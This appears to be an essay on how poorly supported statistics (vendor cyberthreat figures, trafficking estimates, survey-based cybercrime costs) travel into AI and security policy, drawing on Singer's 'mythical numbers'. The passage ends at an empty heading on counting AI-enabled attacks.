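# How unreliable statistics enter AI policy and persist there

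## The kinds of figures used in AI policy and where they come from

In arguments about how governments should treat artificial intelligence (AI), legislators, officials and campaigners quote statistics such as the share of cyberattacks that use AI, the number of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in circulation, the trillions of dollars AI may add to the economy, and the probability that it will cause a catastrophe. Consultancies, security companies, advocacy groups and AI developers produce many of these numbers. Some are based on careful work, but others are unreliable, meaning that their method or data cannot support the claim people use them for, even if that claim turns out to be true. A few become mythical numbers, which people keep repeating although nobody can point to an adequate basis for them.

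In October 2025 the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) released a "Cyber Threat Snapshot" that takes most of its headline figures from vendors, companies that sell products or services against the threats they measure. The figures include a 150% rise in malicious Chinese cyber activity in 2024, an average cost of $10 million for a US data breach, and AI-driven attacks in one in six data breaches. Of the eight credit lines for such figures, seven name CrowdStrike, IBM or Nozomi Networks, all of which are vendors. The other credits a joint government advisory and the FBI for a line about Salt Typhoon, a hacking group associated with China. Most of the headline figures have only a company's name beneath them, whereas the list of incidents that follows has 53 endnotes to news stories, company statements and government notices. This sourcing doesn't make the figures wrong, and vendors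 do see attacks that no agency sees, but the document contains very little official measurement.

### Six kinds of figure

The numbers in AI policy come from quite different procedures, and each procedure has its own way of going wrong.

A *count* is the number of recorded cases of something, such as attacks, complaints or deepfakes. It leaves out cases that nobody noticed or reported. It also rises when the people counting look harder, so better detection can be mistaken for a growing problem.

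A *survey estimate* extends the answers of a sample to a whole population, such as all companies in a country. The most common problem is that the people who answered differ from those who didn't. Respondents may also be guessing. A security manager, for example, often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI.

A *model output* is a figure that someone calculates by entering data and assumptions into a set of equations or a spreadsheet. "Model" here does not mean an AI system. A model output about the future is a projection, which shows what would happen if the stated assumptions held. The result depends mostly on those assumptions, but they are the first thing people leave out when they quote it.

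A *forecast* is an unconditional claim that something will happen, usually by some date, so anyone can check it later. Forecasters tend to be overconfident, and few go back to check their predictions. One exception is a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. On January 14, the researcher made predictions about software engineering in 2026, and a month later found them "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

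An *elicited probability* is a person's stated degree of belief. For example, an expert might put the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at 5%. Unlike an insurer's estimate of house fires, that figure isn't based on a record of past cases. Such answers vary with the wording of the question and with who agrees to reply, but readers can mistake their average for a measurement when it is reported to one decimal place.

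Finally, a *test result* is a score on a fixed set of tasks under fixed conditions. People read it as a measure of general ability, but it depends on the tasks. METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", is roughly the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete half the time. When METR revised its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89, probably because the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

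### Unreliable, false, uncertain, dishonest

Calling a figure unreliable means that it is poorly supported. People can easily mistake this for a claim that the figure is wrong or that somebody lied.

A PwC report cited a survey, but the footnote led to a news article that never mentioned the survey, as The Next Web (2026) reported in July. PwC is one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms. GPTZero, which found the problem, sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has an interest in such findings. The survey may exist and its result may be right, but the figure is unreliable as cited because readers can't check it by following the footnote.

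A false figure can come from someone acting in good faith. In a book that covers the environmental costs of AI, the journalist Karen Hao compared the water use of a proposed Google data centre with that of Cerrillos, a town in Chile. Hao took the town's figure from a government document that gave cubic metres but labelled them litres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the comparison came out 1,000 times too large. Hao (2025) published a correction after a reader, Andy Masley, raised questions. With the right units, the data centre could use 5.33 billion litres a year, about 1.05 times the 5.10 billion used by the town, which has roughly 88,000 residents. The mislabelled figure equals about 160 millilitres per resident per day, less than a glass of water, so dividing it by the population would have exposed the error.

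The word "could" is still necessary in the corrected comparison, which assumes that Google draws the maximum its environmental report allowed for, 169 litres per second all year. Hao defends this assumption by saying that researchers have no agreed discount to apply. The figure is reliable as the most the centre could draw, but not as a prediction of what it would draw.

Uncertainty alone does not make a figure unreliable, because planners can work with a range if they see all of it. Hao also cites researchers at the University of California, Riverside, who estimated that AI demand could use 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of mostly fresh water a year by 2027. The top of that range is more than 50% higher than the bottom. The book's earlier text misdescribed the estimate by saying that AI could "consume" this water. The estimate was of water use, or withdrawal, and some of the water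 that a plant withdraws returns to its source.

Whether a figure is dishonest depends on what its producer knew. *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market Survey Conspiracy* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, describes how staff at two market research companies, Op4G and Slice, recruited people they called "ants" to pose as genuine respondents. The conspirators told the ants how to answer the screening questions and how long to stay on each survey. Between 2014 and early 2025, the companies billed clients over $10 million for tainted work. An invented survey could still be close to the truth by luck, which would make it dishonest but not false. The Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged in Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* describes a charge, not a conviction, against the founder of the shopping app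 nate. Prosecutors allege that the founder told investors that AI ran the app almost entirely, when its automation rate was "effectively zero percent".

### From producer to law

A figure starts with a producer, who holds the data, definitions and calculation steps behind it, together called its derivation. The producer issues a press release that includes the number but little of the derivation. Reporters take the number from the release. Officials take it from the reporters or the release and put it in their own document, which someone then quotes in a speech or uses to argue for a law. In practice, people skip some of these steps or take them in a different order. The chain of documents back to the figure's first appearance is its provenance.

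The claim of a 150% rise in Chinese cyber activity passed from CrowdStrike to a House committee and then to the press. *THREAT SNAPSHOT* (2025), a press release from the House Committee on Homeland Security, credits CrowdStrike for that number but gives no source for its figures on the cost of a breach or the share of attacks on critical infrastructure. Four days later, Smith (2025) credited the committee in the headline *Chinese Cyber Espionage Surges 150%, House Committee Warns*. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, gave the number "according to the snapshot". Nobody had added any evidence, but the headline now gave readers Congress as the authority for the claim. Gaining authority without new evidence is called laundering, a term that does not imply intent to deceive.

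The committee also wrote in the release that the heightened threat landscape "is why" it had advanced three bills, on coordination between agencies, cybersecurity grants to states and localities, and the sharing of threat information. The release can't establish whether a percentage changed any member's vote.

Testimony is a more direct route, because a witness can put a number on the record in person. At the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave AI "a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion", more than a hundred times what the world economy produces in a year. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) includes this figure among the speculative claims made at the hearings. The figure is a model output and is of little use without the model's assumptions.

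### What people cite to officials

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them. Agencies also invite comments when they request information. The file for each proceeding is called a docket, and its comments are one place where the public can see numbers from outside sources enter government.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined what commenters cite. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies that concerned AI closely and had led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. The team dropped anything under two pages, near-identical campaign letters and appended material, which left 2,664. The paper's regression table puts all 2,664 in 26 dockets, so the filters presumably removed every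 comment from the other 14. The team then used a language model to extract the citations. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect, when checked against 101 comments that people had annotated.

Of the 26,540 cited sources, 14,403 (just over half) were websites, a category that includes news stories, company blog posts and technical reports. Much of the grey literature (reports issued outside scholarly journals), including vendors' reports, would fall into this category. Research articles made up about a fifth of the sources, government resources slightly less, and legal sources the small number remaining.

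In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society organisations 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the business rate, though the margin of error runs from under five to nearly fifteen times. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies argue from experience and leave the legal and official references to their associations.

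Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organisation at least once, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. The team had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others do, because an earlier study of food companies had found that pattern. Thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, 38 commenters in all, accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. The method detects self-citation more completely in research articles than on websites, so it may undercount self-citation by companies.

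These findings bear on the worry about regulatory capture, where an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. In one form, information capture, companies supply so much technical material that the regulator comes to depend on it or is overwhelmed by it. If this were happening through comments, businesses should supply more technical evidence than everyone else, but they supplied less. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for information capture. They note that industry has stronger channels in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, and they see the remaining risk in a small set of organisations, not all of them businesses, that keep introducing their own evidence.

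The conclusion is fair but limited, because the comparison holds comment length constant and volume is a large part of information capture. A company that submitted forty dense pages with five footnotes would look restrained by this measure.

### What officials cite themselves

The broadest evidence on the documents that officials write comes from Overton, a database of policy documents from governments, intergovernmental organisations and think tanks. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17.5 million of these documents, on every subject and not just AI. Only 4.7% of government documents cited any scholarly work, compared with 20.9% of documents from intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% of those from think tanks. Citation of other policy documents followed a similar pattern, at 7.4% for governments and 38.0% for think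 tanks. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) found that 3.9% of 18 million scholarly publications from the 2010s were cited in at least one Overton document.

The 4.7% is not the share of government documents with evidence behind them. Overton's software is designed to miss a reference rather than record a wrong one, and it works best on Western reference styles, so it undercounts citations, especially in Japanese and Chinese documents. Murat and colleagues note that officials may also read research without citing it.

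A recorded citation is weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues could not tell what effect the citations had on regulators. They mention Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

A citation count does not show whether the source supports the claim, or whether the source exists. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* lists official documents with faulty citations. A report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had 26 wrong footnotes out of 492, by one count. South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated.

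The seven credits to companies on the House committee's sheet would probably add nothing to either of the Overton study's counts. A vendor's publication, such as a security company's annual report, is not scholarship, and it hardly fits Overton's definition of a policy document, which has to come from a policy-focused source.

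## Mythical numbers: figures repeated without a known basis

The term "mythical number" dates from 1971, when Max Singer of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, published *The vitality of mythical numbers*. Singer examined the claim that heroin addicts in New York City stole $2 billion to $5 billion worth of property a year. RAND, a research organisation, and the US Attorney General both used estimates of this kind. People also assumed that addicts committed about half of the city's property crimes, a claim that supposedly started with a police official.

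### Theft by heroin addicts in New York

These estimates were based on an assumed 100,000 addicts in the city, each needing $30 a day for heroin, or about $1.1 billion a year in total (100,000 × 365 × $30). A fence, who buys stolen goods to resell them, pays a quarter of their value or less. To raise $1.1 billion, addicts would therefore have to steal goods worth $4 billion to $5 billion.

Singer first corrected this calculation on its own terms. Addicts who live by crime typically spend at least a quarter of their time in jail. Some of what they steal is cash, which they don't have to sell. They also pay for much of their heroin by dealing or through prostitution. Singer made generous allowances for all of this and still got about $1 billion a year.

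Singer then asked how much property was stolen in New York overall, since addicts could not have stolen more than the total. Reported theft was about $300 million a year, including $100 million in cars, which addicts rarely stole. But reported theft understated the total, because shops seldom reported shoplifting to the police, and even the insurance industry had no good estimate of total theft. So Singer made a generous estimate for each of the main kinds of theft that addicts committed.

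| Kind of theft | Singer's assumptions | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 1% of the city's $15 billion in retail sales | $150 million |
| Burglary | One in five of 2.5 million households, at $200 each | $100 million |
| Mugging and other robbery | 800,000 robberies, one for every ten residents, at $100 each | $80 million |

The total is $330 million. The 1992 reprint in the newsletter The Arizona Skeptic lists $8 million for robbery, but 800,000 × $100 is $80 million. Even this total assumes that addicts committed every shoplifting, burglary and mugging in the city, so Singer thought $250 million was closer and perhaps still too high. The accepted range was about ten times too large, and Singer thought five minutes of thinking was enough to show it.

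None of Singer's inputs was a measurement either. Singer argued that it would be very surprising if they were wrong by a factor of ten, and that a factor of two wouldn't matter much. But a study cited in the essay's own footnotes fits badly with this. It found that 81 addicts at St. Luke's Hospital had each stolen an average of $9,000 worth of property in the previous year. At that rate, the city's 70,000 street addicts, by Singer's estimate, would steal $630 million a year. The 81 may have been unusually active thieves, and even $630 million is less than a third of the lowest accepted figure, so Singer was still right to reject the estimates in the billions.

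Most addicts paid for heroin by stealing, so the lower theft estimate from this check also implied fewer addicts. Singer put the number nearer 70,000 than 100,000 and ruled out the 200,000 that some people used. That figure would have meant that about one in three of the city's black youths was an addict.

In *Phantom Numbers Haunt the War on Drugs*, a New York Times article about bad drug statistics, Wren (1997) credited Singer with finding that addicts were responsible for "1,200 percent of the reported thefts". Singer's essay doesn't contain that percentage. Dividing $3.5 billion, the middle of the accepted range, by $300 million of reported theft gives about 1,170%, which may be how someone calculated the figure.

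### Why these figures survive

Few people check figures like this, even though five minutes of thought can be enough to expose them. The economist Peter Reuter took up the problem in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (1984), after finding that common estimates still attributed more of certain property crimes to addicts than actually occurred. Reuter thought government agencies produced such numbers because people expected the government to know much more than it did. He saw a large constituency with a "strong interest in keeping the number high and none in keeping it correct" (quoted in Spillane, *The Forgotten Drug War*, 2015). Almost nobody needed the numbers to be accurate, and few academics took any systematic interest in them.

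Reuter thought the most important reason was that the numbers hardly affected what the government did. Everyone already thought the drug problem was big, and an agency would behave in much the same way whether the country had 300,000 addicts or 600,000, so nobody lost anything when a number was wrong. Reuter also acknowledged that changes in the numbers had led to pressure for more funding. The two claims are in slight tension, but they can both be true if the numbers help people argue for money but don't affect how it is spent.

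Reuter returned to the point in *The Mismeasurement of Illegal Drug Markets: The Implications of Its Irrelevance* (1996) and again in Wren's article. The article cites State Department estimates of Mexico's marijuana production, which were 5,655 metric tons in 1988, 30,200 in 1989 and 7,775 in 1991. Reuter attributed the swings to changes in Washington's methods. He said half of all Americans aged 15 to 40 would have had to smoke a joint a day to consume the estimated 1989 crop.

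An official who has to supply a number without data may pick one between other people's figures. In the early 1950s, a US Senate committee under Estes Kefauver announced that gambling took in $20 billion a year. Singer quotes a staff member's explanation that one source had said $12 billion and another $30 billion, so "We picked $20 billion as the balance of the two."

Spillane describes a similar case. In 1919, a Treasury committee reported that the United States had one million drug addicts. It had surveyed doctors, and the 30% who replied reported 73,000 addicts under treatment. The committee scaled this up to 238,000 by assuming that the other doctors were treating addicts at the same rate, then raised it to a million on the grounds that many addicts were not in treatment. The final figure looks like a compromise between the Public Health Service's estimate of 750,000 and the tax authorities'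 estimate of 1.5 million. The historian David Courtwright later put the maximum at about 300,000. Representative Henry Rainey, who headed the committee, had promoted the million figure to newspapers for months while sponsoring tougher drug laws.

Reuter's account does not explain why officials feel they must have a number at all. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to rely on their own judgement. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." A calculation that follows rules looks impersonal, so it protects officials from the charge of favouritism.

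Porter's main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From 1936 Congress required the benefits of flood-control projects to exceed their costs, and railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's calculations. The Corps responded with more detailed and more uniform rules for cost-benefit analysis. French state engineers, who had more prestige and fewer challengers, also made calculations but relied more on their own discretion.

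Outside pressure doesn't always produce bad numbers. The Corps's opponents had money at stake and were willing to check its arithmetic. The drug agencies also had to produce a number, but they had no such opponents.

### The number of trafficking victims

The political scientists Peter Andreas and Kelly Greenhill extended the subject well beyond drugs in *Sex, Drugs, and Body Counts* (2010), a collection of studies of numbers about crime and war. According to a review by Reiter (2011), the contributors argue that such figures are often badly wrong, that political actors choose the ones that suit them, and that hardly anyone challenges them. Smuggling is hard to measure because the people who know most about it are hiding it, and even an accurate count can be ambiguous. If border police seize more cocaine, they may be catching a larger share, or more cocaine may be coming in. In the mid-1990s,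 US and UN analysts used the same satellite footage to estimate the number of Rwandan refugees in Zaire, and their estimates differed by nearly 750,000.

People sometimes choose a number because of how it sounds. Andreas told WNYC, a New York radio station, that UN officials had apparently rounded a $365 billion estimate of the global drug trade up to $400 billion to make it more memorable. An earlier UN figure was $500 billion. *Measuring Global Drug Markets*, which Reuter co-wrote, puts the international trade at perhaps $25 billion, because most of the revenue goes to distributors rather than producing countries.

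One figure the book disputes is the US government's estimate that traffickers move 600,000 to 800,000 people across borders each year. *Human Trafficking* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, describes how the government arrived at it. An intelligence agency took estimates of reported and unreported victims from campaign groups, governments and international organisations, adjusted them statistically and essentially averaged them. Those estimates used different definitions, and most had no published method. One person interpreted, classified and analysed the data and did not document all of this work, so nobody outside the agency could have repeated the calculation. When the agency presented its method to a workshop in November 2005, it provided a one-page overview.

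The auditors also compared the estimates with the number of victims found. The government estimated that traffickers had brought 14,500 to 17,500 people into the United States in 2003, but it certified fewer than 900 victims over four and a half years. If the 2003 rate had held throughout that period, the certified victims would be little more than 1% of the people trafficked into the country. The International Organization for Migration had helped fewer than 8,000 victims in 26 countries since 1999.

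This gap doesn't prove that the estimates were too high, because only victims willing to help investigators could be certified, and the police deported some victims before any agency reached them. GAO concluded only that nobody could rule out an overestimate, and the agency behind the figure broadly agreed with GAO's account of it.

Slate's *More Mythical Numbers* (2006) found that two news agencies had distributed stories about the audit but almost no American newspaper had printed one. The Congressional Research Service (2006), which briefs members of Congress, repeated the figure of 600,000 to 800,000 that December and cited GAO's report in its footnotes. Scholars were not much more careful. Weitzer (2014), in *New Directions in Research on Human Trafficking*, cites a review of 100 academic articles. Few of the articles contained original data, and most treated claims by governments and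 international organisations as evidence.

Reiter complained that Andreas and Greenhill's book never presents a solution. David Feingold, who wrote its chapter on trafficking data, has proposed a modest one, which is to study a particular place or industry repeatedly over time, as epidemiologists do. In *Playing the Numbers*, Feingold (2017) doubted that a global total was worth having even if researchers could improve it, and asked what anyone would do differently on learning that the world had 45.8 million slaves rather than 35.8 million. *Global Trafficking Prevalence Data Advances the Fight against Trafficking in Persons* argues instead that such totals can help if researchers use validated methods and publish enough detail. Both sides agree that the field lacks data from sound samples.

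### What makes a number mythical

These cases suggest four conditions for calling a figure mythical:

1. Nobody can trace it to data and calculations that support it.
2. People repeat it widely.
3. They use it to argue for something.
4. Nobody who could check it stands to gain by doing so.

The fourth is the hardest to test because it concerns motives, but one can at least look for an opponent who would lose money or an argument if the figure were accepted. It also can't be absolute, since GAO looked into trafficking at the request of the chairmen of two House committees.

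Under these conditions, a rough estimate can still be honest work. Australia had no direct count of dependent heroin users, so *How many dependent heroin users are there in Australia?* used several indirect methods and looked for agreement between the results. One method multiplied the number of fatal overdoses by either 100 or 125, assuming that 1% or 0.8% of users die that way each year. Another compared lists of people who had entered methadone treatment with lists of people arrested for heroin offences. The fewer names the lists share, the more users are probably on neither. Each method is weak, but readers can see and change every assumption, so the estimate does not meet the first condition and is not mythical.

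A deliberately false figure becomes a mythical number once people who believe it repeat it and nobody has a reason to check its origin. The fake survey responses from Op4G and Slice had no honest basis, but they may not qualify, because the clients had paid more than $10 million and had much to gain by checking. Intent isn't one of the conditions, and most people who repeat a mythical number sincerely believe it.

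A mythical number can turn out to be correct. American officials used to say that they intercepted 10% to 20% of the drugs entering the country. By one account in Wren's article, the 10% came from a law enforcement official whom Congress had pressed for a precise number. If a careful study had later arrived at 10%, the figure would have been true all along, but mythical until the study gave it a basis. Before then, people quoting it would have had no way to know that it was more accurate than 5% or 50%, both of which an anonymous official told Wren were possible.

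Hao's comparison of a data centre with a Chilean town does not meet the fourth condition, because a reader had reason to question it and Hao published a correction. Vendors' threat figures, such as the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, are more likely to be mythical numbers. Companies that sell defences benefit from high figures, and the criminals can't easily dispute them in public.

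### Whether a useful exaggeration does harm

Campaigners reasonably reply that trafficking is a real and terrible crime, that a large number makes governments pay attention to it, and that even an estimate twice the true number may have done victims more good than harm.

The effect on total budgets is hard to show. Slate said that officials' budgets and power grow with the number, but gave no evidence. According to GAO, US spending on anti-trafficking projects abroad rose from $39 million in 2001 to $92 million in 2003, and then only to $96 million in 2005. Most of the growth came before an estimate for 2003 could have had much effect. The government had committed about $375 million since 2001, and its estimate was a problem for managing that money. It covered a single year, so officials couldn't use it to tell whether trafficking was rising or falling or to decide where to spend.

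Officials who rely on a bad number can also overlook some victims. The US estimate counted only people who crossed a border, so it left out, for example, forced labourers who never leave India. It put the share of victims in commercial sex at 66%, whereas the International Labour Organization, which included trafficking within countries, put it at 43%. GAO found a similar gap in most data collection, which concentrated on women and children in the sex trade and often missed men and forced labour.

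Inflated numbers can also damage trust. The Freedom Story, an anti-trafficking group, acknowledges that activists had an incentive to use them to help the movement grow and raise funds. The group says critics' attacks on the numbers cast doubt on the movement's other claims. This is its impression, not a measured effect, but the group would have liked the high numbers to work.

Tolerance for convenient numbers also helps people who want to play a problem down. After a careful State Department survey, estimates of the dead in Darfur ran as high as 300,000 to 400,000, and the US government declared a genocide. Reiter recounts that the department later stopped relying on the survey and presented a report with an estimate as low as 60,000. Someone who has defended useful exaggeration is in a weak position to object. Numbers can also be too low without anyone intending it. Reuter and colleagues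 (2021) concluded that the main US household survey on drug use misses at least three-quarters of frequent heroin users.

The objection still holds where the right number would lead to the same decision. Singer's $250 million was more than the annual spending on programmes to treat and prevent addiction, so anyone who wanted more treatment had a good case without the extra billions. Similarly, End Slavery Now's *What the Human Trafficking Movement Can Learn from the AIDS Movement Success* reports that experts once estimated that 1.5 million Americans had AIDS, which was about 500,000 too many. The campaign against the disease still succeeded, though that doesn't show that the error helped.

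Under pressure from reporters and other governments during the war of the early 1990s, Bosnia's government announced that 200,000 or 250,000 people had died. Researchers in Sarajevo later found that the toll was probably about half that. As Andreas told WNYC, the massacre at Srebrenica was genocide under either figure, because the definition depends on intent, not on the number of dead.

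## How security companies' threat figures become biased

Officials get many of their figures on cyberattacks from security companies, and even an honest company can publish misleading figures. A company sees attacks on only some organisations, publishes only part of what it sees, and decides what counts as an attack. To find out what attacks cost, it usually has to ask the victims. Any of these steps can bias the figures, making a threat look smaller or larger than it is.

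### Which attacks a vendor sees

A security company gets most of its data from its customers' computers and from the breaches they hire it to investigate. This produces selection bias, an error that arises when the cases observed differ systematically from the cases the claim is about. Organisations that can't afford the company's products are mostly missing from the data. If the company doubles its number of customers, it will also probably record about twice as many attacks, even if attackers target each customer no more often than before.

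Pooling data from many organisations reduces bias but doesn't remove it. Verizon, a US telecoms company that also sells security services, publishes an annual Data Breach Investigations Report with cases from its own investigators, police forces, insurers and other contributors. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used two editions to investigate whether AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms were increasing. From one edition to the next, recorded breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The team thought the fall was probably noise, partly because Verizon's contributors change from year to year. The data also did not include the firm's size for about 70% of the sector's breaches.

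About 87% of the incidents recorded at large firms in the first edition, and 96% in the second, were confirmed breaches, meaning that someone had obtained data without authorization. Attackers surely fail more often than these figures imply. Large firms probably handle failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators only after a breach, so Verizon's contributors seldom hear about the failures.

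### Which cases it publishes

Security companies give away some of their reports and sell others. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue in *A tale of two cybers* (2020) that the free reports are mainly marketing for the paid ones and for protection services. They expected companies to favour cases with a novel technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker. Attacks on activists, journalists, charities and others in civil society often lack at least two of these features, and the victims can rarely pay for protection.

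To test this, they collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Vendors had written 629 of them. The other 71 came from independent research centres such as Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto that investigates digital attacks on civil society. Only 82 of the vendors' reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had found the infrastructure for such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018.

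Vendors and independent centres also blamed different governments. In 35 of the 40 cases where vendors named a state behind an attack on civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia.

The researchers then looked at how vendors had covered three attackers that Citizen Lab had investigated:

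- APT28 is a prominent hacking group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence. In one of its campaigns, 21% of the targets belonged to civil society, and the vendor SecureWorks put the share at 36% in another. Of 57 vendor reports on the group, 15 mentioned civil society and two made it a priority.
- An obscure attacker spent roughly $1,000 on stealing passwords from Tibetan activists. No vendor had reported on the campaign. Another vendor, Recorded Future, did write about the same attacker later, after its methods had become more sophisticated.
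- Tropic Trooper, a moderately well-known group, attacked governments and companies as well as Tibetan activists. None of the five vendor reports about it mentioned civil society, though one, from Trend Micro, listed a domain name containing "tibetnews" among its technical evidence.

This study can't establish how large the bias is, because nobody knows the true share of attacks that target civil society to compare with the 13%. The independent centres also choose their cases, and Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that these centres favour civil society. All three case studies started from the work of Citizen Lab, whose director, Deibert, co-wrote the study.

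The APT28 reports are better evidence than the 13%, because there is at least a rough benchmark to compare them with. The group aims 21% to 36% of its attacks at civil society, and 15 of the 57 reports (26%) cover civil society targets. That share would be about right if each report covered a single target, but many describe the group's targets in general, and a general description that leaves out a fifth or more of them is misleading.

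Because of this selection, people who rely on vendors' reports will underestimate how often governments hack activists and overestimate how sophisticated a typical attack is.

### What counts as an attack

A security company's total for attacks can change enormously depending on whether it counts every time a criminal scans a computer for weaknesses, every phishing email (a message designed to trick the recipient) that arrives, or only break-ins.

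In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) discussed a claim that criminals made 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The team assumed that about 3,000 people carry out such attacks. Each would have made some 160,000 attempts a year, or about 500 a day, and succeeded only a handful of times. They suspected that the figure counted every phishing email, or perhaps every scan.

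Another source counted about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first quarter of 2025, a pace of 10,000 a year. The 2022 figure of 493 million is nearly 50,000 times as large, a gap far too big for any real change between 2022 and 2025 to explain. Both counts may be correct under their own definitions, but the larger one is misleading when someone quotes it as if 493 million companies or people had faced a criminal trying to extort them.

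### Surveys of victims

Estimates of what cybercrime costs often come from surveys. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, explains why this method can fail badly even if the sample is representative.

The calculation itself is simple:

estimated total = (population ÷ number of respondents) × sum of the losses they report

If a survey of 5,000 people is used to estimate a total for 200 million, each respondent represents 40,000 people, and each dollar reported adds $40,000 to the estimate. One false claim of $25,000 therefore adds $1 billion. In the paper's example, which has only 1,000 respondents, a single claim of $50,000 adds $10 billion.

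Overstated and understated losses don't cancel out the way errors in many surveys roughly do, because losses can't be negative. A victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500, so it would take 50 such victims, all claiming to have lost nothing, to cancel one invented loss of $25,000.

In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, surveyed about 4,900 people on identity theft and estimated losses of $15.6 billion. It had rejected two answers that would have added $37.3 billion. Its estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, which led Florêncio and Herley to conclude that either losses had plunged in 2006 or all three estimates were extremely noisy. If the agency had kept the two answers, its 2006 estimate would have been about $53 billion, between the other two, so a steady series of estimates is weak evidence that any of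 them is right.

Single answers matter this much because a few victims suffer most of the losses. Among complaints that the US Internet Crime Complaint Center referred to the police, the median loss was $575, but the mean was $5,580. Florêncio and Herley model such losses with a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for wealth. The share of losses W that falls on the worst-hit fraction P of victims is then W = P^k, where k gets closer to zero as losses become more concentrated. The ratio of the mean to the median here gives a k of about 0.054, so the worst-hit 1% of victims would suffer 0.01^0.054, or about 78%, of all losses.

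Victims are also rare, so a large survey may include hardly any. One survey of 4,000 people found that 4.25% had suffered identity theft and that 1.7% of those had lost their details to phishing, which means its findings about phishing victims came from three people.

Finally, victims may be more likely than non-victims to answer a survey. For a rare crime, the estimated share of victims is roughly the true share times the ratio of victims' response rate to non-victims'. If half the victims reply but only a tenth of the others do, the estimate will be nearly five times too high. Florêncio and Herley think this happened in a 2007 phishing survey by Gartner, a research and consulting firm. Gartner's rate was ten times higher than three estimates that didn't use surveys, though one of those was Florêncio and Herley's own.

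The paper goes too far in saying that the bias is always upward. Exaggerations and recording errors do push estimates up, but most samples will miss the few people with the largest losses, which makes the total too low. In the paper's own wealth example, a survey of 1,000 households has only about a one in ten chance of including any of the richest 0.01%, who hold about 11% of the wealth. Some victims also don't know that they lost anything, or are too embarrassed to say. If everybody answered honestly, a survey would usually come out somewhat low and occasionally much too high.

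### Later estimates of what cybercrime costs

Researchers have since moved away from a single total. In 2013, Ross Anderson and colleagues estimated the cost of each type of crime separately. *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (2024) reports that their estimates of the typical citizen's yearly cost ranged from hundreds of dollars for tax and welfare fraud to a few cents for newer crimes such as botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Anderson and colleagues also separated direct losses from indirect costs and spending on defence. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes the indirect costs of online fraud as about ten times the direct losses. The total "cost of cybercrime" can therefore be very large or fairly small, depending on whether it includes tax fraud and security software.

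A follow-up seven years later found that payment fraud had doubled but cost the average citizen less. Counting crimes is therefore a poor way to track losses.

A 2016 study by Sasha Romanosky found that incidents cost companies a mean of $6 million and a median of $170,000. The mean was about 35 times the median, so it is a very poor guide to what a typical company should expect. Yet IBM (2026) and other vendors usually put a mean in their headlines. Florêncio and Herley advised discarding any loss estimate published without a median.

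Insurance records are an alternative to surveys. In 2010, an executive at the insurer Chubb said that the industry had no data on expected losses or financial impact. By July 2026, Verizon could report median costs from about 70,000 US insurance claims, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business Study Finds Median Breach Costs Have Nearly Doubled Since 2019* (2026). Insurers have a reason to check claims before paying them, so an invented loss is less likely to enter their records than a survey's results. The data still leave out uninsured organisations, which may be smaller or less careful than insured ones.

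### Why attacks that use AI are hard to count

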